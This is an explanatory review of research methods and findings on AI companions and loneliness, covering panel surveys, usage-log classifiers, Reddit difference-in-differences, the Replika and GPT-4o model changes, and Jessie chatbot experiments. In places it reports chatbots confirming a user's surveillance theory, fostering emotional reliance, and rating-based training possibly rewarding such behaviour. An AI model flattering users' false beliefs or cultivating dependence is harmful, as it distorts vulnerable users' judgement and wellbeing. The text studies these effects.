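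A within-person analysis deals with this by comparing people with their own usual level. Roughly, researchers subtract each person's average over all the surveys and fit the equations to what remains. The woman who usually answers 6 now scores −2 in April, so her return to 6 no longer looks like a rise above normal. Someone who is always lonely and always on Character.AI scores zero on both and contributes nothing to the result, though he would have strengthened a correlation between different people. Shyness, a bad childhood or life in a remote village can't explain the result, as long as their influence stays constant during the study. Researchers need at least three surveys for this, because with two they can't separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

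Within-person analysis gives stronger evidence than a comparison of different people but weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because it does not rule out causes that change during the study, such as Owen's separation.

### Four surveys in a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia over 12 months. In four surveys, participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they had felt (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company.

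Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question, went on to use chatbots more, and people whose use increased went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

So whether chatbots seem to make people lonelier depends on the measure used. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn argues that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a few months of chatbot use would be expected to change passing feelings first. That is plausible, but measurement error could also explain the difference. A single question is a noisier measure of how lonely someone was to begin with than the broader measure is, so the adjustment for earlier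 loneliness is less complete and a false path from use to loneliness is more likely. The single question is also where the researchers found such a path.

To check for outside causes, the researchers asked about major life events, such as breakups, moves and becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, a breakup tended to precede lower social connection but not more chatbot use, so separations like Owen's probably don't account for the main result. Slower changes are harder to capture. If a woman asks ChatGPT in April how to save a failing friendship, her question would count as social use, but she may well be lonelier in August whatever it answers.

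Of the 2,149 people who answered at least one survey, 979 answered all four. Folk and Dunn urge caution and call their analyses exploratory, meaning that the results suggest a hypothesis more than they test one. The path from loneliness to chatbot use is the better supported of the two because it appeared on both measures.

### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* comes from largely the same team as the *Nature Human Behaviour* study. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and then surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured three aspects of use (intensity, companionship and self-disclosure). None of these, as measured in the first survey, had a significant direct path to well-being a year later. The estimates were −0.03 or −0.04 standard deviations.

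The researchers' main claim concerns *indirect* paths, which they estimate with *mediation* analysis, a method that tries to find the steps by which a cause produces its effect. They propose that heavy early use leads to heavy later use, which lowers well-being. To estimate the indirect path, they multiply the coefficients for the two steps. For intensity, early use predicted later use with a coefficient of 0.42, and later use was associated with lower well-being with a coefficient of −0.08, so the product is about −0.03. For self-disclosure and self-described companionship, the indirect paths were −0.02. They were statistically significant but tiny, since −0.03 standard deviations is roughly 0.04 points on the seven-point well-being scale.

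Timing is a bigger problem than size because the researchers measured later use and later well-being in the same survey. The second step is therefore a correlation at a single point in time, adjusted for where people started. Unhappiness in the month of the follow-up could have caused the heavier use.

Extending the invented example shows this. Suppose that one in seven of the 700 people who were not lonely at the start becomes lonely during the year, whether or not they used a companion at the start. Suppose also that use a year later depends partly on habit and partly on how people feel by then. Among the 70 original users, 8 of the 10 who became lonely still use a companion, as do 30 of the other 60. Among the 630 non-users, 27 of the 90 who became lonely have started using one, as have 27 of the other 540.

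| At the start | People | Lonely a year later | Using a companion a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a companion | 70 | 10 (14%) | 38 (54%) |
| Did not | 630 | 90 (14%) | 54 (9%) |

Early use has no effect on loneliness here, since 14% of people become lonely whether or not they were early users. But early users are far more likely to be later users, and 38% of later users are lonely, compared with 11% of later non-users. A researcher running a mediation analysis would multiply the strengths of these two links and report that early use increases loneliness through continued use.

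In this invented case, the direct path would have to come out slightly favourable to companions to cancel the false indirect one. The real study's direct estimates were slightly unfavourable, which counts a little against this explanation. However, the 95% confidence interval for intensity ran from −0.13 to 0.06. A direct path of 0.03 would be enough to cancel the indirect one, and it is well within that range.

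The researchers also tested how much their result depended on timing. They had no measurements of use between the two surveys, so they simulated them by mixing each person's early and late scores in different proportions and adding random noise. The link between use and well-being stayed negative throughout, which they take as a sign of robustness. But the simulated scores contain no new information about what people did during the year. The link also weakened as the early scores made up more of the mix. That would happen if recent use does the most harm, or if current unhappiness drives current use.

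### Did chatbots replace human company?

*Living with AI Companions* attributes the lower well-being mainly to reduced contact with people. Participants who used chatbots more at the follow-up spent less time with others in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17), and those who spent more time with others reported higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the two sets of coefficients gives indirect paths of about −0.02 from chatbot use to well-being.

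Displacement means that contact fell because chatbot use rose. The researchers asked about in-person contact only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether it fell. If a man lost his job between the surveys, he would stop seeing his colleagues, whom the question explicitly counted as company. He would also have more free time for Character.AI and be less happy. He would fit the displacement pattern even though his chatbot use hadn't caused the loss of contact. A better test would measure contact, use and well-being on at least three dates, and the researchers recommend more frequent measurement. Trials that take AI away, such as the one by Zhao and colleagues, test displacement more directly.

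### The 63% who did not return

Nearly two-thirds of the original participants are missing from the follow-up, mostly because the researchers couldn't contact the roughly 60% of the original sample who were no longer active on Prolific. About 92% of those still active took part. But people may leave a paid survey site for reasons connected with their well-being, such as finding a full-time job.

Those who returned had started with lower well-being, used chatbots less intensely and were more often single than those who didn't. Ignoring these differences could lead to badly misreading the averages. Agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 among everyone at the start and 4.41 among those who returned after a year on Character.AI. At least part of that drop arises because less satisfied people were more likely to return.

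To deal with this, the researchers used a *Heckman correction*. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their original answers and the number of tasks they had previously completed on Prolific. From this they calculated the *inverse Mills ratio*, which is high for people who returned despite a low estimated chance of doing so. It is about 0.35 for someone with an 80% chance of returning and about 1.40 for someone with a 20% chance. They then added this ratio to the equations predicting later use, contact and well-being.

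Someone who was unlikely to return but did probably has an unmeasured reason, such as boredom or being out of work. If such reasons also affect well-being, well-being will vary with the ratio, and the equation can allow for this. The ratio made almost no difference in the well-being equations, which is mildly reassuring.

The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no effect of its own on the outcome. The study uses the number of completed Prolific tasks, since committed survey-takers are easier to find again a year later. The assumption that this number has no effect of its own is reasonable for well-being but doubtful for in-person contact. People who answer surveys for hours a day are probably at home more and see fewer people, and participants who were more likely to return did spend less time with others. The correction is therefore least trustworthy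 for in-person contact, on which the displacement claim depends.

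## Usage logs and changes to the product

Chatbot companies keep usage logs of what people type, so they can study the same users a year later without having to find them again. These logs cover millions of people, including many who would never answer a questionnaire. But the logs belong to the companies, so the main studies of emotional use come from OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

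### How a log study works

Researchers first sample either conversations or users. One devoted user may have forty conversations in a week, as many as forty occasional users combined, so a percentage of conversations is not the same as a percentage of users.

Next, they label the conversations. Nobody can read a million chats, and most users haven't agreed to let staff read theirs. So the researchers write a *classifier*, a question that a language model answers for every conversation, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, wrote 25 of them. Five are broad and look for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or issues with self-esteem. The other 20 look for specific cues, such as a user expressing affection. The model checks for a specific cue only if a related broad classifier has flagged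 the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, but it misses any cue in a conversation that the broad classifiers failed to flag.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and these add up over a conversation. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, and researchers flag any conversation that contains a flagged message. A conversation of 10 ordinary messages then has about a 10% chance of a false flag, and one of 50 has about a 39% chance. Long conversations would look more emotional just because they are long. In their platform study, Phang and colleagues avoided this by having the model classify each conversation as a whole.

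The wording of the question can also create a finding. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when the chat is ordinary. It recommends including a "nothing notable" option.

To protect privacy, researchers then keep only labels or totals. OpenAI's system stored the labels under an internal user number, without the text. Anthropic's tool, Clio, groups similar conversations, has a model describe each group, and drops groups that contain too few people. In 2026, Anthropic ran the tool, by then called Anthropic Insights, for outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. These researchers received descriptions and counts but no chats, and they were free to publish findings that Anthropic might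 not like. Each study used a new random sample, which makes it harder to identify anyone. But researchers can't see dependence develop this way, because they can't follow the same person from month to month.

Some researchers also match the labels to users' survey answers, to check whether emotional conversations come from people who feel attached. Phang and colleagues could do this for only about 400 people, who had answered their survey and chatted mostly in English. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend set off the classifiers for affection and seeking support more often than the others did. This suggests that the classifiers' results reflect how users feel about ChatGPT, at least on average.

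### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak to ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. In an earlier sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the classifiers had flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats.

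Researchers compared heavy users with a random sample of people who used voice mode. Anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on any day joined the heavy group and stayed in it. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often than the random sample did, in some cases more than twice as often.

The researchers then calculated what share of each person's conversations set off each classifier, for about 6,000 heavy users who chatted mostly in English. For most classifiers, that share was at or near zero for most people. In the top tenth, the classifiers went off regularly, and for a few people they went off in more than half of their conversations.

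Suppose nine in ten users have emotional conversations 1% of the time and the remaining tenth have them 50% of the time. That tenth then accounts for 85% of the emotional conversations, although the average across all users is 5.9%.

Everyone in this analysis was already a heavy user of voice mode, so the top tenth is a much smaller share of all ChatGPT users. Phang and colleagues also ranked people separately for each classifier, so the people whose conversations had the most pet names may not be the ones whose conversations showed the most signs of loneliness.

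The researchers followed the heavy users for up to three months and fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of emotional conversations. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most lines were flat or falling, and a few rose. The falls may reflect how people were selected, because they joined the group on a day of unusually heavy use. If they were also unusually emotional that day, their lines would tend to fall afterwards even if their habits had not changed. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in people's lives caused the rises, which is one reason they ran a randomised trial alongside the log study.

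### What the companies have counted

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started from about 4.5 million conversations and classed 2.9% as "affective", a category that includes coaching, counselling and relationship advice. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Before counting, the researchers removed conversations in which people used Claude to write stories or dialogue. It is reasonable to exclude novelists, but this filter may also have removed some people who regularly write love stories with themselves as characters.

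Users' messages became slightly more positive over the course of these conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that people usually begin by describing a problem, so their tone may lift as they discuss it. The researchers did not analyse individual users or follow them over time, and they say this makes emotional dependence difficult to study.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026 were requests for advice on what to do in one's own life. This is higher than the earlier figure but doesn't show a large increase, because most of the requests were about health, careers or money. Only 12% of the requests, or about 0.7% of all conversations, were about relationships.

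In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could weaken users' judgement, which they defined as making someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. One model screened 1.5 million Claude conversations from a week in December 2025 and removed irrelevant ones, such as most coding conversations. A stronger model then rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe".

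According to Anthropic's summary of the results, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's theory that they were under surveillance. Severe attachment appeared in about 1 in 1,200 and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500.

More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The model rated reliance as moderate in roughly 1 in 480 conversations. If people had rated all of those as severe, the true rate of severe reliance would be about 1 in 400, and the model would still have been within one level on each of them.

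The study's findings fit the suspicion that attachment leaves people more open to influence. Conversations with stronger attachment had more potential to distort users' judgement. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, those with stronger attachment also more often contained signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them. However, the same model rated attachment and distortion from the same transcript, which alone may explain why an intense conversation scored highly on both. Long conversations also leave more room for signs of either.

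Among chats that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic doesn't know why. As Claude improved, people may have sent less feedback about plain errors, so these conversations made up more of the rated chats. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings may be rewarding the wrong behaviour.

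OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most widely quoted estimate, that about 0.15% of active users and 0.03% of messages in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people. The category combines emotional dependence with problematic use, because OpenAI's guidelines for it refer to exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

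| Chatbot and date | Counted in | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, spring 2025 | Conversations | Advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, role-play | 2.9% |
| Claude, spring 2025 | Conversations | Companionship and role-play only | Under 0.5% |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Users active in a week | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT, October 2025 | Messages | Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.03% |
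| Claude, December 2025 | Conversations | Severe attachment | 0.08% |
| Claude, December 2025 | Conversations | Severe reliance | 0.04% |
| Claude, March–April 2026 | Conversations, after filtering for unique users | Requests for guidance on one's own life | About 6% |

These figures can't show whether Claude or ChatGPT has more attached users, because they count different things in different units. A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly figure for ChatGPT could range from 0.15%, if OpenAI's classifiers flag the same people every week, to nearly 7.8%, if they flag entirely different people each week.

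### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose that 0.15% of users really are emotionally attached in OpenAI's sense. Suppose also that a classifier catches 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Attached | Not attached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
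| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier correctly flags 90% of the 1,500 attached users, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the nearly one million others. As a result, it flags 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the share who are actually attached, and only about 12% of the flagged users are attached. OpenAI acknowledges this *base-rate problem* in a footnote that compares its task to testing for a rare disease.

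Researchers who know the error rates can correct for them. If f is the share of users the classifier flags, the true share is

(f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the numbers above, this gives (0.011335 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.15%. But the result depends heavily on the specificity, which is hard to measure precisely enough. Suppose OpenAI's 0.15% is the uncorrected share that its classifiers flagged. The true share is then about 0.06% if the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity 99.9%, but about 0.28% if they are 50% and 99.99%. In its post, OpenAI doesn't give either error rate or say whether it corrected its figure, though it does warn that small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

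Reading a sample of flagged conversations would show how many are false alarms. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, only about 1 in 6,600 unflagged users is attached, so someone who checked a thousand would probably find none.

False alarms can also hide real improvements. Suppose an update halves the number of attached users in the example, from 1,500 to 750 in a million. The share of users that the classifier flags falls only from 1.13% to 1.07%, so a manager watching that number would conclude that the update had done almost nothing.

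### What the logs leave out

Like surveys of current users, usage logs don't show what happens to people who quit. If someone stops their nightly chats with ChatGPT, OpenAI's logs don't show whether they started going out again, switched to Replika, or became too depressed to type.

Logs from one company also miss what people do on other apps. If someone uses Claude for spreadsheets and Character.AI for romance, Claude's logs will contain only the spreadsheet work. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play and warns that apps built for role-play or companionship may have very different patterns.

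Even when someone uses only one app, its logs contain only what they typed. A user may lie awake until they have checked for a reply and never mention it. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, but the rest may have had support they didn't mention. The transcripts also can't show whom people would have asked if Claude hadn't been available.

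### Difference-in-differences and the Reddit study

Researchers can better judge cause and effect when something outside users' control changes what they can do. If ChatGPT went down for a day in only one country, nobody there would have chosen to stop using it, and researchers could compare them with users elsewhere, who had an ordinary day. Such an event is called a *natural experiment* because it partly substitutes for random assignment.

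A common way to analyse one is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers take the change in the affected group and subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

If the share of lonely posts rises from 4% to 6% among chatbot users and from 3% to 4% among other people, the estimated effect is 2 − 1 = 1 percentage point. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the chatbot the users' share would also have risen by 1 point. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers usually check whether the two groups' shares changed by similar amounts beforehand, but that check would miss a sudden event like Owen's separation.

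*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a study led from Aalto University in Finland, applied this method to Reddit users. The researchers identified Replika users by phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. The comparison groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted in forums about films or cute animals. The study was not a natural experiment, because people chose when to start using Replika.

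To make the groups similar, the researchers estimated each person's *propensity score*, the probability that someone with their posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress would be in the Replika group. They then compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people in the voice-assistant group, and between 5,849 and 6,770 in each of two other comparison groups.

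Relative to these groups, the share of Replika users' posts that software classified as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points. The share with signs of suicidal thinking rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people, which the researchers count as a benefit.

The loneliness result depends on the three comparison groups, where loneliness fell by 0.30 to 0.47 on the paper's measure of change. Among Replika users, it hardly changed (0.03). The matching could have produced this difference. A film fan who sounded as lonely as a Replika user may have been having a bad year and returned to normal in the next, while the Replika user, if usually lonely, would have stayed lonely with or without Replika.

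The dates are a further weakness because people may start using Replika long before their first post. Someone may have talked to it happily for two years and joined the forum only when something went wrong. Posts in the Replika forums also all fall in the later period. If they count towards that period's total, some of the increase could come from people describing their companions in a forum where loneliness is a common topic.

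The researchers also interviewed 18 users of AI companions. One had stopped seeing a need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." Another had used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. These accounts show how a companion could replace human contact for one person and support it for another, but interviews with 18 volunteers can't establish which happens more often.

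The paper states that it can't establish true causality, because events in people's lives may explain the changes. Aalto University's press release, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, nevertheless calls the study one of the first "causal, long-term examinations" and quotes one of the researchers as saying, "Over time, people stop reaching out." The Reddit evidence for this was mixed. The ratio of Replika users' replies to other people to their own posts fell compared with that of voice assistant users, but not compared with that of users of the film and animal forums.

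### When Replika and GPT-4o changed

In early 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, which had been available to subscribers. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated this as a natural experiment in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. The researchers propose that when a companion's intimate behaviour suddenly changes, users may feel that it is no longer the same partner. Users who feel this way are grieving as well as complaining about a missing feature.

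The event has an advantage over the Reddit study because users did not choose when it happened. But Replika removed the feature worldwide, so there was no comparison group of romantic users who kept it. Users who had never paid for the feature could serve as one, though they probably differ from those who had. The company may also have adjusted its filters several times afterwards, which would make it harder to compare behavior before and after the change. A company could avoid these problems by testing a change on a random group of users first.

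Users reacted similarly when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back for paying users after protests, then announced that it would withdraw the model again in February 2026. People who campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o called the newer models "cold" and "soulless".

Judging by their posts, some users were almost certainly grieving. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user who was "in full grief mode" and wished they could have said goodbye. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments, a Japanese user describes crying all morning.

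Not all of the anger was grief, however. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* interprets the campaign as grief from attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable, but some of the English comments complain about poor reasoning and uneven performance. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts by theme. About 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, and 21% concerned the campaign itself or users' rights. As with outages, the most upset users are the most likely to post, so none of these studies can show how common grief was.

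Even real, widespread grief would not show that the chatbot had been bad for people. Two invented Replika users, with well-being scored from 0 to 10, illustrate why.

| | If they had never used Replika | While using it | Just after losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Replika helped Anna and harmed Ben, but both their scores fell by 3 points when it changed, so a study that began the week before the update would record the same drop for each. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how Anna and Ben would have been without Replika, which they can't learn from the update. They would also need to follow both for months afterwards, since Anna may soon return to 4, or go higher if she kept some of the confidence she gained.

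The distress is still a harm in itself, and the company's decision caused it. That is a reason for the company to give people notice and a chance to say goodbye, whether they are more like Anna or more like Ben.

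## Single-session experiments and the problem of demand effects

In a single-session experiment, researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate how lonely or upset they feel. They then randomly assign each person to talk to a chatbot or do another activity, often for about 15 minutes. Afterwards, participants answer the same questions again, and the researchers compare how much each group's answers changed. Because assignment is random, the researchers can use the other group to estimate how lonely the chatbot users would have been without the chatbot.

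Asking participants how lonely they are both before and after a 15-minute session makes the result more precise, because people differ much more in how lonely they are than in how much their loneliness changes in that time. But it also gives participants a good idea of what the researchers are looking for.

### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports a widely cited set of these experiments. It was first released as a working paper, and the *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version in 2026. The researchers began with app reviews. Reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave Replika an average of 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 from the others. The researchers point out that lonely people may give higher ratings anyway, so they then ran experiments.

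The working paper's first experiment used a version of GPT-3 called Jessie, which the researchers had instructed to be creative and very talkative. Some participants knew that Jessie was an AI, while others thought they were chatting with a person. The remaining groups chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or spent 15 minutes alone without any device, person or pet. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale.

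| Activity | People analysed | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jessie, introduced as an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Jessie, introduced as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The researchers conclude that the chatbot reduced loneliness as much as a person did and more than YouTube did, but the groups are too small to establish either claim. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between chatbot and person, calculated from the reported averages and test statistics, runs from about 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the person's. The chatbot's advantage over YouTube is 3.7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 8. Its advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, at nearly 12 points, but about 40% of that is because people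 who sat alone became lonelier.

The table covers only 227 of the 601 people recruited. About half failed a check on what the questions had asked them, which many seem to have found confusing, but the results held when the researchers included them. The researchers also dropped the 63% who did not believe that the "human" Jessie was human. Belief is a post-treatment variable, and the people who were fooled may have had the best chats, so the large drop in that row is weak evidence that believing in a human partner helps.

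### A week of chats, and feeling heard

In the second experiment, people talked to a GPT-4 version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported their loneliness once a day. The analysis covers the 314 chatbot users and 362 controls who completed all seven days. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before the chats and 30.7 afterwards, and it fell after each day's chat.

The relief does not seem to have lasted until the next day. If it had, the chatbot group would have begun its sessions less lonely than the control group. But on the three days for which the working paper gives the control group's average loneliness (37.1, 35.0 and 33.1), the chatbot group's average before chatting was about the same. Loneliness declined over the week in both groups, no faster among chatbot users. The 2024 abstract describes an AI companion that "consistently reduces loneliness over the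 course of a week", whereas the abstract of the published *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

Chatbot users dropped out more often than controls (23% against 14%), probably because their daily task took 20 minutes and the controls' took under two. The researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts.

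To find out why the chats helped, they then randomly assigned 1,381 people to one of three GPT-4 chatbots. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with a formal assistant that avoided emotional responses. It did not fall with a chatbot that could only help with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. People also rated how well the chatbot had understood them. These ratings of *feeling heard* averaged 71 out of 100 for Jessie, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. Feeling heard statistically accounted for more of Jessie's advantage than how competent the chatbot seemed.

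The experiment shows that Jessie's combined features reduced reported loneliness more than the assistant's did. It is weaker evidence that feeling heard was the reason. Jessie also had a human name and a friendlier typing notice, and its messages lacked the label "Message generated by AI system". People rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same questionnaire, so those who had enjoyed the chat may have given favourable answers to both.

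The published version also tests whether self-disclosure or distraction could explain the benefit, and concludes that neither is enough alone. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the chatbot reduced loneliness more than journaling or YouTube did, and the loneliest people benefited most. Some of their larger benefit may be regression to the mean, since people with unusually high scores tend to score closer to average when measured again.

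### The Guangzhou experiment

The way a chatbot makes someone feel better can also affect how well they cope alone. *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026) tested this with 380 adults in Guangzhou, China. Participants described a recent upsetting event, then exchanged three messages each way with a chatbot built on GPT-5.5. One version helped people reinterpret the event and choose something to do about it. The other soothed them, stressed that it would always be available, and encouraged them to come back for comfort. Participants rated the two versions as similarly warm and helpful.

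Both groups' negative feelings fell by about 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. Some of this was probably the ordinary fading of a bad mood, which the study could not measure because every participant used a chatbot. After a three-minute break, participants read about another setback and wrote down how they would deal with it, without AI. Their negative feelings fell again, by 0.99 points in the coping group and 0.71 in the reassurance group. Raters who did not know which chatbot each person had used also gave the coping group's answers slightly higher marks (7.9 against 7.6 out of 12). However, the raters gave marks for reinterpreting the situation and planning a feasible action, which the coping group had just practised with their chatbot.

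The reassurance group scored one point higher than the coping group on needing the AI for similar relief in future, and 0.63 points higher on intending to rely on it. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so it can't show whether reassurance increased reliance or coping advice reduced it. When participants could choose between another AI response and written guidance, 37% of the reassurance group and 28% of the coping group chose the AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.063). Wang says that three turns cannot establish emotional dependence, and calls the outcome "short-term AI-reliance intentions".

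### When participants only imagine a chatbot

Participants in some experiments never talk to a chatbot. For *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, published in *Psychology & Marketing*, Gupta, Saxena and Kataria asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and chatting with a digital friend (described in Petrova, 2026, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*). Half read about a chatbot with high emotional intelligence and half about one with low. The students then rated how they expected to feel. Those who imagined the more empathetic chatbot expected better psychological well-being but less connection with other people.

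The experiment measured what students believe an empathetic chatbot would do to their social ties, not the ties themselves, and such beliefs can be wrong. In the first Jessie experiment, people who were about to talk to the AI expected to score 43.6 afterwards on a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection, but they scored 34.5. Students may be just as wrong about their friendships, which also change too slowly to be affected in the time it takes to read a scenario.

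A second experiment had some of its 350 students imagine the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which strengthened both expectations. Six months after the first article, Petrova's *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (2026) covered the same research. It notes that the students read imagined scenarios, but its headline reports damage to real relationships.

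### Why the questions invite the expected answer

Suppose Owen takes part in a Jessie experiment. He rates his loneliness at 60 out of 100, chats for 15 minutes with a kind chatbot, and then sees the same questions again. He can easily guess that the researchers hope his score will fall. He also can't tell exactly whether he is at 60 or 52, so giving the lower number is easy and doesn't feel like lying, while repeating 60 might seem ungrateful.

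If D is the average number of points by which a group lowers its scores to fit what it thinks the researchers want, then

measured benefit = true benefit + (D in the chatbot group − D in the control group).

Demand effects therefore cancel out if both groups feel the same pressure. In the Jessie experiments, the pressure probably differed between groups. Participants who spent 15 minutes with a chatbot that could only convert units had little reason to think it was meant to reduce loneliness. The purpose of the experiments was also easy to see. In the week-long and three-chatbot experiments, participants had to pick the topic of the questions from "Loneliness", "Joint pain" and "Nutritional advice", and the researchers excluded anyone who got it wrong. In the week-long experiment, this check came on the first day, before six more days of chats.

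Owen might also feel less lonely because he expects the chat to help. This is a placebo effect rather than a demand effect, since his feelings change as well as his answers. But a company couldn't credit the improvement to the chatbot's design.

### Ways to reduce or measure the bias

Disguising a study's purpose makes it harder for participants to guess the expected answer. Researchers can mix the loneliness items with questions about boredom, hunger or the website. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about. Wang told participants only that the study concerned emotional experiences with an AI assistant, but did not ask what they thought its purpose was.

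Researchers can also ask about loneliness only after the session. When De Freitas and colleagues did this with 713 people, loneliness averaged 25.6 with Jessie and 36.9 with the limited chatbot. This 11.3-point gap was slightly larger than the 9.2-point gap when people also answered beforehand, so the earlier questions do not seem to have created the effect. This fits with *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments*, which describes a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston that found asking beforehand increased precision without introducing bias. Even without the earlier questions, though, people who get a loneliness questionnaire straight after a caring chat can guess its purpose.

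*Active controls* give the comparison group something to do that seems about as likely to help. Another human is a good control for Jessie because people in both groups would expect to feel less lonely, and Jessie had no measurable advantage in that comparison. The limited chatbot fills the same 15 minutes but is a poor control because people would expect less help from it.

*Behavioural outcomes* make pleasing the researchers take more effort, since returning to a chatbot takes longer than clicking to say you would. Wang's results suggest how much the choice of measure can matter. The reassurance chatbot had encouraged people to come back, and the questionnaire then asked whether they would. When Wang removed the items that most closely repeated the chatbot's message, the difference in perceived need shrank by 27% and the difference in intended reliance by 34%. The difference in what people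 actually chose was inconclusive.

Researchers can also create a demand effect on purpose to see how large it could be. They tell some participants that they expect high scores and others that they expect low ones. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) introduced this method. If participants tend to go along with these hints, and the hints are stronger than anything they would have guessed for themselves, the result without demand effects lies between the two groups' results.

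Here is how this might work for loneliness, with invented averages after the session:

| | Told "we expect people to feel less lonely" | Told "we expect people to feel lonelier" |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly chatbot | 26 | 30 |
| Limited chatbot | 34 | 38 |

These numbers are consistent with a benefit of between 34 − 30 = 4 points and 38 − 26 = 12 points. Even if demand effects had shifted scores in the original comparison as much as these hints did, the friendly chatbot would still have helped.

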